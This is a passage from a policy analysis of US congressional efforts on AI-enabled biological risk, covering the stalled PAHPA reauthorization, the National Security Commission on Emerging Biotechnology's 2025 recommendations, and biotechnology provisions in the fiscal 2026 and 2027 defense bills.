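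House Republican leaders considered the FDA's shortage rules outside the scope of PAHPA, although H.R. 4421 included some supply chain provisions for ASPR. Pricing was a smaller part of the written dispute. The study of prizes is the closest the HELP Committee's summary comes to the subject, and neither of the Congressional Research Service's overviews lists pricing as an obstacle.

It also does not list AI as an obstacle. Its overviews of the House bills mention no AI provision, but they are only two pages long and also omit section 407, so they could have left out a minor AI clause. The House committee's health subcommittee never took up the Eshoo–Crenshaw companion to the assessment bill, which is better evidence of the committee's priorities. Eshoo had helped open the renewal in February, so the subject had an advocate close to the talks, but she was in the minority and her party had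 withheld support from the Republican bills.

### The lapse and the December 2024 package

Many PAHPA provisions expired at the end of September 2023, with little immediate effect. Most were authorizations of appropriations, which approve spending on a program up to a stated amount. Congress can keep funding a program after its authorization expires, and did so in fiscal 2024 for the main hospital and health department grants. A smaller group of provisions set end dates for powers and bodies, including the power to temporarily reassign state and local staff in an emergency and several advisory committees for children, older people and people with disabilities.

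Congress extended seven of these provisions through spending laws. The first extension ran to December 31, 2024, and a March 2025 law extended them to September 30, 2025. Some then continued until January 30, 2026, according to the Trauma Coalition's *Reauthorization of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act (PAHPA)* (2026), a letter from groups that include surgeons and emergency physicians.

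PAHPA's lapse showed that Citeline and the Global Health Technologies Coalition, an advocacy group for medical research, exaggerated in calling it "must-pass" legislation. Because funding continued and short extensions covered the worst gaps, party leaders faced no deadline to force a compromise. That hurt new provisions far more than old ones. Congress could extend an existing advisory committee with one line in a spending law, but it could not extend the AI study, which had never become law.

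PAHPA's best chance of renewal came in December 2024, when congressional leaders included it in a large spending bill, H.R. 10445. According to the Congressional Research Service, the text reflected parts of both the House and Senate committee bills, which suggests the negotiators had settled much of the dispute over scope. The December 17 draft (U.S. Congress, 2024) also covered many other subjects, including limits on investment abroad and the naming of a veterans' clinic in Plano, Texas.

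President-elect Trump's transition team then objected to the bill's size and scope. Congress removed the PAHPA renewal along with many other provisions, according to Catherine Murphy of the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials (*The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, 2026). The shorter law that passed, the *American Relief Act, 2025*, has a section titled "National health security extensions" among its public health items, but no PAHPA renewal.

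The Congressional Research Service does not record whether the AI study survived the negotiations. If it did, it failed with the rest of the renewal. Murphy's account does not suggest that anyone objected to the study. S. 2333 expired a few weeks later, when the 118th Congress ended, and AGORA now lists section 407 as defunct.

By then the study proposed in section 407 was also less necessary. It overlapped heavily with a National Academies study of how AI could increase biological risks, which President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had told the Defense Department to commission. The National Academies published that study in March 2025. Supporters of an AI provision in PAHPA would therefore have needed a new proposal, such as regular updates or a duty for ASPR to act on the findings.

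The Trump administration made renewal harder in 2025. Its budget for fiscal 2026 proposed moving parts of ASPR to the CDC, eliminating some programs and giving others to a new assistant secretary for a "Healthy Future". The Congressional Research Service noted that some of these changes might need new legislation. Congress had to consider whether to renew programs for about five years while the administration was trying to break up the agency that ran them.

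### The Dunn–Trahan bill

Two members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee restarted the process in early 2026. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican and physician, took over the bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who had founded a bipartisan Pandemic Preparedness Caucus in 2020. They renamed it the Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act, keeping the acronym but dropping the word "pandemic", and asked interested groups for comments.

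The American Hospital Association (2026), a traditional supporter of PAHPA, replied with three priorities: money for the Hospital Preparedness Program, a stronger medical supply chain and protection against cyberattacks. Congress had cut the program from $520 million in fiscal 2003 to $240 million in fiscal 2026. The association also asked Congress to treat ransomware attacks, which had already shut down hospital systems, as a hazard that the program's money could help hospitals prepare for. Its letter does not mention AI.

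The American Society for Microbiology's *ASM Responds to RFI on PAHPA Reauthorization* (2026) asks for a coordinated plan for overseeing research on dangerous pathogens. The White House had halted the previous policy in 2025 and had not yet replaced it, and the society said that the National Institutes of Health had canceled grants without a transparent review. The society also backed two sections of the 2023 Senate bill, section 106 on testing wastewater for disease and section 404 on high-containment laboratories. Although several of its requests concern biosecurity, it did not mention section 407, which was in the same title as section 404.

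In *GHTC responds to request for information on PAHPA reauthorization* (2026), the Global Health Technologies Coalition concentrated on BARDA, asking for $775 million a year for its work on influenza and emerging diseases and explicit authority for it to invest in mRNA technology. The coalition also wanted Congress to attach the PASTEUR Act to the reauthorization. Under that act, the government would pay for access to new antibiotics regardless of how many doses it used. The letter discusses novel pathogens but not AI. Premier, a company that negotiates purchases for hospitals, asked for clearer federal leadership, real-time data on supplies and a modernized stockpile.

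Murphy's article also covers a Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security panel on PAHPA. John Knox, ASPR's principal deputy, described the agency's plans to shift more responsibility to the states. Phyllis Arthur of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, the industry's trade association, said that BARDA and BioShield gave companies the steady funding they needed to take risks. Tom Inglesby, who had pressed Congress in 2023 to have ASPR report on AI, spoke about uncertainty, stockpiles and protective equipment. AI does not appear in Murphy's summary, but Murphy was writing for state health officials and may have left out remarks that mattered less to them.

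Dunn and Trahan introduced their bill on November 24. In *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026), Trahan spoke of measles and flu, while Dunn cited new Ebola strains, a suspected plague incident in Russia and Iran's nuclear ambitions. Neither sponsor's statement mentions AI, so they evidently did not think it would help win support for the bill. According to the announcement, the bill would support state health departments and hospitals, speed up countermeasures, strengthen the stockpile and increase congressional oversight. The bill could still include an AI study, since the equivalent provision in 2023 took up only one section of 49 and a press release could easily have omitted it.

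### Whether PAHPA was open to AI

The events of 2023 and 2024 suggest that lawmakers were willing to address AI through existing biodefense legislation and that the renewal failed for other reasons. HELP accepted an AI study within months of the first bills on the subject. The known obstacles were disputes over drug shortages and the size of the package, along with a crowded legislative calendar. Provisions with much more support than the AI study, such as the wastewater program, also failed.

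Later events suggest that the people who depend on PAHPA gave AI little priority. The provisions on wastewater testing and containment laboratories were also dropped in 2024, but the microbiologists were still requesting them by section number in 2026. None of the hospitals, microbiologists or global health groups above did the same for section 407. A renewal has room for only so many additions, and each group had its own funding to protect and changes to request.

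Their silence also has innocent explanations. The American Hospital Association said it was sending only the three most important of its several suggestions, so AI may have ranked lower. None of the replies described above came from the four organizations that endorsed the Markey–Budd assessment bill in 2023. The National Academies had also finished a similar study, and by 2026 people worried about AI could raise their concerns elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service did not include PAHPA in its November list of AI-biology measures.

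Indifference among health groups therefore explains the missing demand in 2026 better than it explains the failure in 2024. An AI provision could enter the bill in 2023 because two senators on the right committee wanted it, and it needed no lobby as long as it cost little and no one objected. The senators' support would not be enough for a stronger measure. Requiring AI companies to submit models for testing would draw opposition, and PAHPA's usual supporters have given no sign that they would use their influence to help pass it.

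### Prospects in the 120th Congress

The Dunn–Trahan bill had less than six weeks to become law when its sponsors introduced it. If it lapses, Dunn will not be in the House to reintroduce it, since he announced his retirement in January 2026, according to the McDermott+ (2026) newsletter. Trahan would be the most natural person to do so, and her party will control the House. The Republicans who kept FDA shortage rules out of the 2023 House bills will no longer set the Energy and Commerce Committee's agenda.

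If Democrats win the Senate, Sanders would ordinarily become chair of HELP again, because he has been its senior minority member since Republicans took the chamber in 2025 and Cassidy became chair. His return would make a broad renewal like S. 2333 more likely, with drug shortages and perhaps the AI study back in it. A broad bill would also draw the complaint that sank the December 2024 package. It would need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster and the signature of a president whose team made that complaint.

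A separate policy change could help the case for an AI provision. Executive Order 14239, which transfers more responsibility for disasters to the states, also replaces the all-hazards approach with one that Murphy describes as "risk-informed". If Congress wrote that idea into PAHPA, it would have to decide which risks deserve special attention, and supporters of an AI provision could argue that AI-enabled biological risk is one of them. They could start from HELP's 2023 text, but they would no longer have Eshoo, who had worked on both PAHPA and the AI bill in the House.

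## The commission's 2025 report and its recommendations on AI and biology

While the PAHPA renewal stalled, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology was also advising Congress on biology. Section 1091 of the fiscal 2022 defense act, which became law in December 2021, told the commission to review how advances in biotechnology "and related technologies" would affect national defense, and that phrase left room for AI. The commission's *Interim Report* (2023) lists ten topics that Congress told it to consider, including global competitiveness, the military use of biotechnology, data sharing and the workforce, but not AI or epidemics.

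### Origin, members and method

Congress modeled the biotechnology commission on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which it had created in the defense act for fiscal 2019. The AI commission's final report, in 2021, was mostly about competition with China, but it also warned that AI could help an adversary engineer deadlier pathogens. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the AI commission and then served on the biotechnology commission. Unlike the AI commission, the biotechnology commission included four sitting legislators, who could introduce its proposals themselves.

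The commission's four members of Congress were Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, and Representatives Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat. Most of the eight outside members came from industry, defense or intelligence, and none had made a career in public health. Jason Kelly, head of the synthetic biology company Ginkgo Bioworks, was the first chair, and Michelle Rozo, a molecular biologist who had worked on technology policy at the National Security Council, was vice chair. Dov Zakheim had been the Pentagon's comptroller, Dawn Meyerriecks had run the CIA's science and technology directorate, and Paul Arcangeli had been a staff director at the House Armed Services Committee. Angela Belcher is a biological engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Alexander Titus had worked on biotechnology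 at the Defense Department.

By April 2025 Kelly had left, Young was chair and the commission had 11 members. Young, one of the hosts of the Senate's AI Insight Forums, and Schmidt had both already worked on AI.

The commission held its first official meeting in April 2023 and spent two years on research. By November 2023 it had contacted about 340 organizations, including 174 companies or industry associations and 60 government departments, agencies or offices, ASPR among them. It interviewed more than 1,800 people and unanimously approved its final report, which has a classified annex. Because it consulted so many companies, the commission heard a great deal about what slows them down, which helps explain why so much of the report concerns regulation, capital and factories.

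### The commission's early view of AI risk

In its December 2023 interim report, the commission saw AI mainly as a way to speed up biology. The report describes models that predict protein structures and so help drug developers design better molecules. Its three lines of work on AI are encouraging its use, improving the biological data used to train it, and "exploring safeguards" against misuse. The commission noted that other government bodies had already studied AI's promise and risks in depth, and said it was "specifically interested" in helping experts adopt the technology responsibly.

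The report covered weapons in a separate chapter on misuse, where the commissioners promised to examine whether new technologies lower the barriers to causing harm. They noted that no codified best practices existed for screening DNA orders or for building safeguards into the machines that make DNA. But they also thought the government was too preoccupied with weapons, and complained that discussion of biotechnology in much of the Defense Department "focuses overwhelmingly on bioweapons" when biology could also supply fuel, materials and medicines. Their first three legislative proposals were meant for the farm bill.

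A month later the commission's staff published four short papers on AI and biotechnology, which the National Academies' *Workshop Background Reading* (2024) reprints. The papers contain the commission's most careful treatment of AI risk. The commissioners advised the staff on them but did not necessarily endorse them.

The opening paper names three main risks. The first on its list is that the United States might fail to use AI in biotechnology and lose ground to its competitors. The others are that AI could help someone create and spread a harmful biological agent, and that inaccurate models could waste researchers' time. The paper thus treated falling behind as a risk on the same footing as a biological weapon more than a year before the final report.

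The third paper tries to say who could do what with which tool. It separates chatbots from biological design tools and amateurs from experts, which gives four combinations:

- **An amateur with a chatbot** could gather what is already known about a pathogen. The risk the staff identified was that such a person might wrongly believe they had everything needed to make a weapon.
- **An expert with a chatbot** might get help with troubleshooting or brainstorming, but the staff saw no risk of concern at the time.
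- **An amateur with a design tool** was also no concern, because the tools required knowledge of both biology and computer science.
- **An expert with a design tool** could design a more harmful pathogen, or one that escapes screening or detection.

The staff concluded that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon at the time. The information chatbots provided was already on the internet, and introducing a mutation into a virus takes hands-on training that a chatbot cannot give. Cross and Carus would make a similar argument in 2025. The staff's conclusion applied only to the models of January 2024, and they urged developers to think about guardrails before chatbots became more sophisticated. They also acknowledged that the evidence was thin in both directions. Few studies had measured the risk, and although researchers had used design tools to generate potentially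 risky genetic sequences on a computer, nobody had shown that such a sequence would work.

The distinction between amateurs and experts could also break down. The staff papers mention a company that had connected a chatbot to a suite of biological design tools, which would let people without computer skills use them. Only the company's employees had access.

Most of the policy options in the last paper would promote AI in biology, but three concern risk directly. Congress could have NIST establish an independent group of experts from universities and industry to assess AI models for biological dangers. Agencies and scientific journals could agree on guidance for publishing the code of potentially harmful models. The intelligence agencies could assess future risks from AI and biology every year in an unclassified document, possibly with a classified annex. The NIST option, which is close to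 part of what CAISI does today, would have given the commission a concrete position on testing models at the time.

To support the case for systematic ways of assessing AI risk, the staff papers also cite Titus's statement to the Senate's AI forums, which Schumer's office had published. At least one commissioner had therefore raised biology in the forums.

### The report of April 8, 2025

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), on April 8, four months later than planned. The commission made 49 recommendations and asked for at least $15 billion over five years to attract more private capital into the industry. Its two-track strategy is to "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." It warned that the United States had about three years to act before it risked falling behind permanently.

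AI is central to the commission's argument. The commissioners argued that AI is turning biology from a science of discovery into one of design, much as chemical engineering changed chemistry in the 1880s. They expected a "ChatGPT moment" for biotechnology and warned that if China reached it first, the United States would never catch up.

Much of the evidence for the Chinese threat is about manufacturing. In a 2024 industry survey, 79 percent of responding US biopharmaceutical companies depended on WuXi AppTec or other firms based in China for at least part of their production. The evidence on AI is weaker. The main example is BioMap, a company founded by the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Baidu. BioMap announced a life-science model that it said had more than 100 billion parameters and was the largest of its kind, but size alone does not show that a model is useful.

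In 2023 the commission called the United States the global leader in biotechnology. In 2025 its chair and vice chair wrote that the country was falling behind in key areas, although later chapters of the report say it still leads in biotechnology research and development by a shrinking margin. The case for urgency therefore rests on that trend, on a few sectors, and on the prediction that the United States could not regain a lost lead.

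### The recommendations that involve AI

Only one of the 49 recommendations contains the term "AI", but AI plays an important part in the explanations of several others. The table lists ten recommendations and shows whether the commission said Congress "must" or "should" carry out each one. The commission used "must" for its 18 top priorities.

| Number | What the commission asked of Congress | Part played by AI | AI treated as |
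|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2e | Should require the Defense Department and other security agencies to train their workforces in biotechnology | Staff would follow its convergence with AI and the threats that result | Both |
| 3.3c | Should require the Defense Department to put military uses of emerging biotechnology into wargames | Planners would weigh it alongside AI and cyber operations | Both |
| 4.1a | Must authorize the Energy Department to create a "Web of Biological Data" | Combined data for training models | Means of progress |
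| 4.1b | Should authorize NIST to write standards that make US biological data "ready for use in AI models" | Data in a form models can use | Means of progress |
| 4.1c | Should authorize and fund an Interior Department program to sequence life on public lands | New genetic data for research and models | Means of progress |
| 4.1d | Should authorize the National Science Foundation to establish a network of "cloud labs" | Automated experiments that produce training data | Means of progress |
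| 4.2a | Must oversee existing policies, and add powers if warranted, to keep "bulk and sensitive biological data" from China | Chinese military researchers could exploit the data with AI | Hazard |
| 4.3a | Must establish Centers for Biotechnology in the National Laboratories | Supercomputers and large-scale data collection | Means of progress |
| 4.4a | Must direct the executive branch to advance "safe, secure, and responsible" biotechnology research and innovation | AI protein design is outpacing the rules, and machine learning could help judge unfamiliar sequences | Hazard |
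| 6.1d | Should require the State Department to form reciprocal agreements on sharing biological data | Allies' data in AI-ready form | Means of progress |

Six of the ten recommendations treat AI as a means of progress, two treat it as a hazard, and two do both. Some of these classifications are debatable. The text on the Centers for Biotechnology mentions supercomputers but does not name AI, and the hazard in 4.2a is a rival government with good data. If the hazard group covered only accidents and misuse of the technology itself, it would contain only 4.4a. A few other recommendations mention AI in passing. For example, 3.3a would add biotechnology to the rules on American investment in China, which already cover AI.

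In its 49 recommendations, the commission did not ask Congress to have AI models tested for biological dangers. A January 2024 staff paper had described options for a NIST group to do this testing and for guidance on publishing harmful code, but the commission recommended neither. Among the paper's other options, cloud labs became recommendation 4.1d, the proposed data office became the Web of Biological Data, and an office to compare the United States with its competitors became recommendation 1.3a.

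### Data, laboratories and computing

The four recommendations in section 4.1 of the commission's 2025 report are based on the history of AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind model that predicts protein structures and won its developers a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that scientists had filled over decades, mostly one structure at a time and under strict quality rules. The commission infers that other parts of biology need similar collections before AI can make comparable advances in them. Researchers may now spend months finding, cleaning and combining data from different agencies and laboratories.

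The Web of Biological Data would be a single entry point to these sources. The Energy Department would assign one of its National Laboratories to run it, starting with data from federally funded research. NIST would define "AI-ready" data over two years. Such data would have to include machine-readable descriptions and experimental controls, and be available through a programming interface within a year of collection. NIST would put the definition into effect over the next three years, and changes to federal acquisition rules would extend it to large datasets produced with federal money.

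The other two would produce new data. The Interior Department would begin by sequencing organisms in five national parks, then expand to 20 more parks and finally to other federal land. The National Science Foundation would pay for at least two new cloud labs, which scientists program and control remotely, and later at least three more. Reciprocal agreements under 6.1d would add data from allies such as Australia, where governments have invested heavily in RNA research.

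Recommendation 4.3a would set up six Centers for Biotechnology within the 17 National Laboratories, giving researchers access to equipment too expensive for most universities or small companies. The commission also lists "risk-assessment testbeds" among the national infrastructure that biotechnology lacks, one of the few mentions of safety work in the part of the plan devoted to progress.

These proposals are specific and plausible, and the Protein Data Bank is a good precedent. They also bear on the danger that the staff had taken most seriously in 2024, because better data on bacteria and viruses would improve biological design tools, including for an expert who wanted to cause harm. The commission planned access controls for the Web of Biological Data, but its discussion of them is about privacy and commercial secrets. It distinguishes human from non-human data and notes that farm yields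 or manufacturing conditions may be proprietary. Its list of examples, which it said was not exhaustive, does not mention data that could help a model design a more dangerous pathogen. Congress could close this gap fairly easily, since the commission already wanted safeguards proportionate to the sensitivity of each type of data.

### Safety and DNA synthesis

Recommendation 4.4a addresses accidents and misuse. The commissioners thought the government relied on two blunt tools, research moratoriums and regulated lists of dangerous organisms. Lists work when scientists know what to worry about, but they fail for emerging risks such as AI-designed proteins. Agencies are also slow. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening orders for synthetic DNA, and the resulting framework covered only federally funded research. As of February 2025 the standards were voluntary, although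 the industry wanted enforceable ones.

The commission proposed that Congress could create a new body, probably in the Commerce Department, to:

- look for emerging risks, with laboratory tests of equipment and "advanced tools", a no-fault system for reporting problems and protection for whistleblowers
- pay for research on safety, including the use of machine learning to judge how worrying an unfamiliar sequence is
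- enforce DNA synthesis screening, on which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar later introduced a bill
- modernize the Federal Select Agent Program and license the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens
- spread best practices at home and abroad.

The phrase "advanced tools" might cover biological design tools, so the new body might have been able to test some AI models. The recommendation would not require developers to hand over their models, however, and the Markey–Budd assessment bill had the same weakness.

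In most other respects the commission's plan is the reverse of the Markey–Budd bills, which relied on the health department. The commission's 2025 report lists the scattered activities that a consolidated approach would cover, including ASPR's DNA screening guidelines, laboratory oversight at the National Institutes of Health, and the select agent work of the CDC and the Agriculture Department. The commission argues that many of these agencies see biosafety and biosecurity as peripheral to their missions. If Congress followed the advice, much of the work would move from agencies overseen by the health committees to a department overseen by the Senate Commerce Committee, on which Young sits.

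The commission favored the Commerce Department partly for its "culture of promoting innovation and economic development", along with its experience in setting standards through NIST. An agency with that culture may be reluctant to enforce rules against the industry it promotes. Congress faced the same problem with the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. But the existing arrangement has little to recommend it either, because the health department has been responsible for DNA screening guidance since 2010 and has produced nothing binding.

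### Money and detail

The most expensive research proposal is a grand challenge to make biology "predictably engineerable" (4.3b), so that scientists could design a cell as confidently as an electrical engineer designs a circuit. The commission asks for at least $5 billion for it over five years, a third of the whole request. The recommendation does not mention AI, so it is not in the table, but the commission says elsewhere that AI will make this kind of engineering possible. Counting it among the means of progress would put that group far ahead in proposed funding.

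In discussing recommendation 4.4a, the commission gave no dollar figure for the new safety body. It gave none in discussing the data recommendations either, so any comparison is imperfect. For scale, it estimated that its first recommendation, a National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, would cost $32 million over five years.

Section 4.1, on data, is more detailed than section 4.4. It takes up 11 pages and gives phases, the number of parks and laboratories and, for much of the work, deadlines. Section 4.4 takes up four pages, and about half of that describes what is wrong with the present system. The commission gave the new body a long list of duties but no timetable, and called it "one solution", so Congress could adopt 4.4a without creating it. The obligation to advance safe and responsible research is so general that almost any administration could claim to be meeting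 it.

Congressional staff can turn a proposal into a bill fairly quickly if it specifies an agency, a definition and a schedule. But Section 4.4 would have required them to settle the hardest questions themselves, including which powers to take from which agencies.

### Whether competition crowded out safety

The obvious criticism of the report is that it puts competition ahead of safety. The count of recommendations and the loss of the model-testing option both support this criticism. As a remedy, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which had endorsed the Markey–Budd assessment bill, has proposed reserving 1 to 2 percent of biotechnology spending in general for biosafety and biosecurity. On the commission's $15 billion, that would be $150 million to $300 million over five years, or $30 million to $60 million a year. Even the higher figure is only 6 percent of the funding for the grand challenge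 in 4.3b.

A reserve of this kind would keep safety work from being the first thing cut in negotiations and would give the body in 4.4a a budget. Creating the reserve would not settle how the money is spent, so all of it could go to laboratory training and ventilation, which are worthwhile but have nothing to do with AI.

The commission took this approach partly because its mandate was biotechnology and national security. It deliberately left the full range of biological threats to others, naming the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private group that has studied them for years. The United States has no offensive biological weapons program, while the State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea do. The commission argued that the best deterrent is to master the technology needed to detect an attack and develop vaccines quickly.

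The commission also drew a lesson from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, after which industry figures called for a pause on large AI experiments and the government took a year to create the AI Safety Institute. In the commission's view, that slow reaction lowered confidence in the government's ability to oversee a powerful technology. The commission wanted working oversight of biotechnology in place before the field had its own breakthrough, so that nobody would need to stop research in a hurry. This is a good argument for strong early rules, but the commission said little about what the rules should be.

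The commission's remaining argument is that whoever leads in biotechnology will set its norms, which holds only if the leader has norms to offer. Because DNA screening was voluntary in the United States, American diplomats had no binding domestic standard to recommend to other countries. One of the commission's four principles for action was to work on biosafety and biosecurity standards with other countries, "including China where prudent."

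How much the imbalance matters depends on who is most likely to cause harm. Faster American progress probably helps against a hostile state with its own scientists, since that state will advance anyway and the United States will need better detection and treatments. But the same progress also makes more capable tools and data available to lone experts and careless laboratories, so safeguards have to keep up. The commission considered both kinds of threat and called the potential of non-state actors to exploit biology "deeply concerning", but it designed most of its program to counter hostile states.

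### The hearing and the committees

A House Armed Services subcommittee held a hearing on the report the day it came out. The subcommittee was a natural place to start because the commission had to report to the defense committees. Recommendations 3.2e and 3.3c, on training and wargames, were within the subcommittee's jurisdiction.

Most of the AI recommendations were outside the Armed Services Committees' jurisdiction, because the work in chapter 4 would fall mainly to the Energy Department, NIST, the National Science Foundation, the Interior Department and Commerce. The Armed Services Committees could include such provisions in the annual defense bill, but they would need the agreement of the chairs of the committees that oversee those agencies. The commission expected to spend the next 18 months, until it was due to dissolve, working with members of Congress and their staffs to get its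 proposals introduced and passed.

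## How the commission's proposals moved through defense and science bills

The commission's congressional members introduced its main proposal on April 9, 2025, the day after its report came out. The National Biotechnology Initiative Act (S. 1387, H.R. 2756) would have the president run a program to coordinate federal work on biotechnology. It would also establish a National Biotechnology Coordination Office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. The office would cover research, regulation, the workforce and national security. The commission's summary of the bill does not mention AI, but the office would matter for work that combines AI and biology because the commission's proposals on data and laboratories involve at least four agencies.

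More than a year later the bill had not passed, and in May 2026 the commission was still asking readers of its newsletter to advocate for it (NSCEB, 2026). That summer the House Appropriations Committee offered a modest substitute. In a report on a spending bill, it endorsed central coordination and directed the White House budget office to report on federal biotechnology spending and regulatory overlaps.

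### The fiscal 2026 defense act

The commission's ideas moved much faster through the armed services committees. In July 2025 the House committee approved at least eight biotechnology provisions and $34 million for research and data gathering, according to Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills*. Four of the provisions came through the subcommittee on cyber and innovative technologies, where Ro Khanna, one of the commissioners, was the senior Democrat.

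The Senate committee's bill would have created a Biotechnology Management Office in the Pentagon, required a department-wide strategy, and called for guidelines on the "ethical and responsible" use of biotechnology. NSCEB's *SASC Recognizes Importance of Biotechnology in Shaping Conventional Warfare* (2025) reports that the committee also proposed three additions of $5 million each for AI-ready biological data and another $5 million for an "AIxBio Sandbox". All four funding lines cited the commission's recommendations by name, unusually direct evidence of its influence.

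House and Senate negotiators released a compromise bill on December 7. The House passed it 312 to 112 and the Senate 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on December 18, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The law firm Goodwin (2025) traces the act's Pentagon biotechnology provisions to the commission's report. They include the Management Office and the strategy, which became section 246.

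Section 245, "Biological Data for Artificial Intelligence", is the part of the act closest to the commission's ideas on AI. GovWin IQ's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* (2026), written for government contractors, describes it as covering requirements for biological data in AI applications. GovWin marks the section as new, meaning neither chamber's draft defense bill contained it, although the Senate committee had proposed money for the same purpose.

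The section resembles recommendation 4.1b, on AI-ready data, but is narrower. The commission wanted NIST's standards to eventually cover large federally funded datasets across the government. A section in the research title of a defense act usually governs only the Defense Department. Other agencies, such as the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department, pay for much of the biological research that AI developers would want to use.

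Congress similarly scaled back Section 246. The Senate committee's version of the strategy would have included a plan for a grand challenge like the one for which the commission had requested $5 billion. The final text instead requires the Pentagon to assess the benefits of one, according to *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a summary from the Association of American Universities.

Three sections for the intelligence agencies concern China. Section 6703 bars the agencies from contracting with Chinese military companies engaged in biotechnology, and section 6616 requires a strategy for filling gaps in their knowledge of Chinese investment in American biotechnology firms. The Senate intelligence committee had approved versions of both in July 2025, according to NSCEB's *Biotech a High Priority for Intelligence and National Security in Committee-Passed IAA* (2025). Section 6708 orders a National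 Intelligence Estimate (a formal joint assessment) of China's progress in biotechnology, including where it uses AI. None of the AI provisions on GovWin's list requires anyone to test a model for biological danger.

The best-known biotechnology measure in the act, the BIOSECURE Act, has little to do with AI. It became section 851, and it bars federal agencies and recipients of federal grants and loans from using equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern". These include biotechnology companies on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies and others that the White House budget office designates through a national security process, according to Goodwin's *BIOSECURE Act Included in Final Draft NDAA Compromise Text* (2025). The final version keeps the core of the text the Senate passed in October. Negotiators narrowed its coverage and closed a gap that could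 have affected federal health programs, according to Hogan Lovells' *US House Passes FY 2026 NDAA that Includes BIOSECURE*. The House had passed an earlier version in September 2024, seven months before the commission published its report.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

Both armed services committees returned to biotechnology in June 2026. The House committee's bill, H.R. 8800, would establish prizes for biotechnology research and let the Pentagon's Industrial Base Fund support biomanufacturing. It would also require pilot programs for wastewater monitoring at military installations and for detecting pathogens without knowing in advance which one to look for. According to NSCEB's *Biotech Further Cemented as Top Tech Priority for Defense* (2026), another pilot would support cloud laboratories, at least one of them for biotechnology, where authorized researchers would generate high-quality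 data. Field's comparison of the two bills, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), lists no equivalent in the Senate's.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill, S. 4784, has less on research but contains the most substantial measure on misuse to pass either armed services committee. Section 1654 would require the defense secretary to develop a framework for evaluating and reducing the biosecurity risks of AI models, and the Pentagon could not buy models inconsistent with it. Section 882 would stop certain contractors from giving sensitive synthetic biology information to foreign entities of concern. The committee also asked for a briefing on using AI to detect biological threats.

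The procurement ban gives section 1654 leverage that the Markey–Budd bills lacked, because a company would have to satisfy the framework to get Pentagon contracts. But the ban would apply only to the Pentagon's own purchases. A developer could sell the military a version with stronger safeguards and offer the public a weaker one, and a company with no military customers could ignore the framework.

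NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) lists section 1654 among the bill's key biotechnology provisions, although the commission had not recommended such an evaluation.

House members then tried to add many of the commission's other proposals on the floor. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists 13 amendments, six from the two House commissioners, Stephanie Bice and Khanna. Bice submitted the whole National Biotechnology Initiative Act as amendment 466. Two others would build up data and measurements for biology, and one of Khanna's would treat genetic data systems as critical infrastructure. None of the 13 would require tests of AI models.

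The list covers submitted amendments, whether or not the House adopted them. The amendment numbers run as high as 1234, but the House allowed votes on only 320 amendments to the bill, so most of those submitted never reached the floor. Khanna's proposals on critical infrastructure reappeared as separate bills in September, which suggests that the House had not adopted them. Senators Todd Young, the commission's chair, and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, sponsored the Senate versions, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell.

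The House rejected the first rule for debating the defense bill, approved another by three votes on July 21, and passed the bill the next day by 216 to 212. Under the rule, the text sent to the Senate also included the Safeguard American Voter Eligibility Act, an unrelated and contested elections bill. In the Senate, a motion to end debate on whether to take up S. 4784 failed on July 14 by 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026).

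By August, House and Senate leaders were negotiating informally, according to My Military Benefits' *House Passes 2027 NDAA, Senate Next* (2026). The bill does not seem to have become law by early December, which is late but not unusual. The fiscal 2026 act went from compromise text to the president's signature in 11 days in December 2025, and negotiators would have to work about as quickly to finish before the 119th Congress ends on January 3. If they fail, the Senate committee's framework for AI models will lapse along with the cloud laboratory pilot.

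### Bills that treat biology as a resource for AI

The armed services committees could write data rules and laboratory programs for the Pentagon. The commission's larger plans for biological data needed civilian agencies, and members of Congress introduced separate bills for those plans, most in March 2026. The agencies in the table are those the commission proposed in its report.

| Bill | Agency | What it would do |
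|---|---|---|
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (H.R. 7907, S. 4069) | NIST | Set definitions, standards and resources so that certain biological datasets are ready for AI |
| Web of Biological Data Act (H.R. 9307, S. 4770) | Energy Department | Create a single point of entry to high-quality biological data, especially federal data |
| America's Living Library Act (H.R. 7832, S. 4023) | Interior Department | Collect, catalog and sequence organisms on public lands |
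| Cloud Labs to Advance Biotechnology Act | National Science Foundation | Support automated laboratories that researchers use remotely |
| SCALE Biology Act (H.R. 8981) | NIST | Develop standard measurements and methods for engineering biology |

The bills depend on one another to some extent. The standards act would define usable data, the living library and the cloud laboratories would produce more of it, and the web would let researchers find it. If Congress passed only the web bill, scientists could search many federal collections from one place but might still spend months cleaning the data they found. The standards act is therefore the most useful one to pass first, and probably among the cheapest, because it mainly calls for definitions and guidance from NIST.

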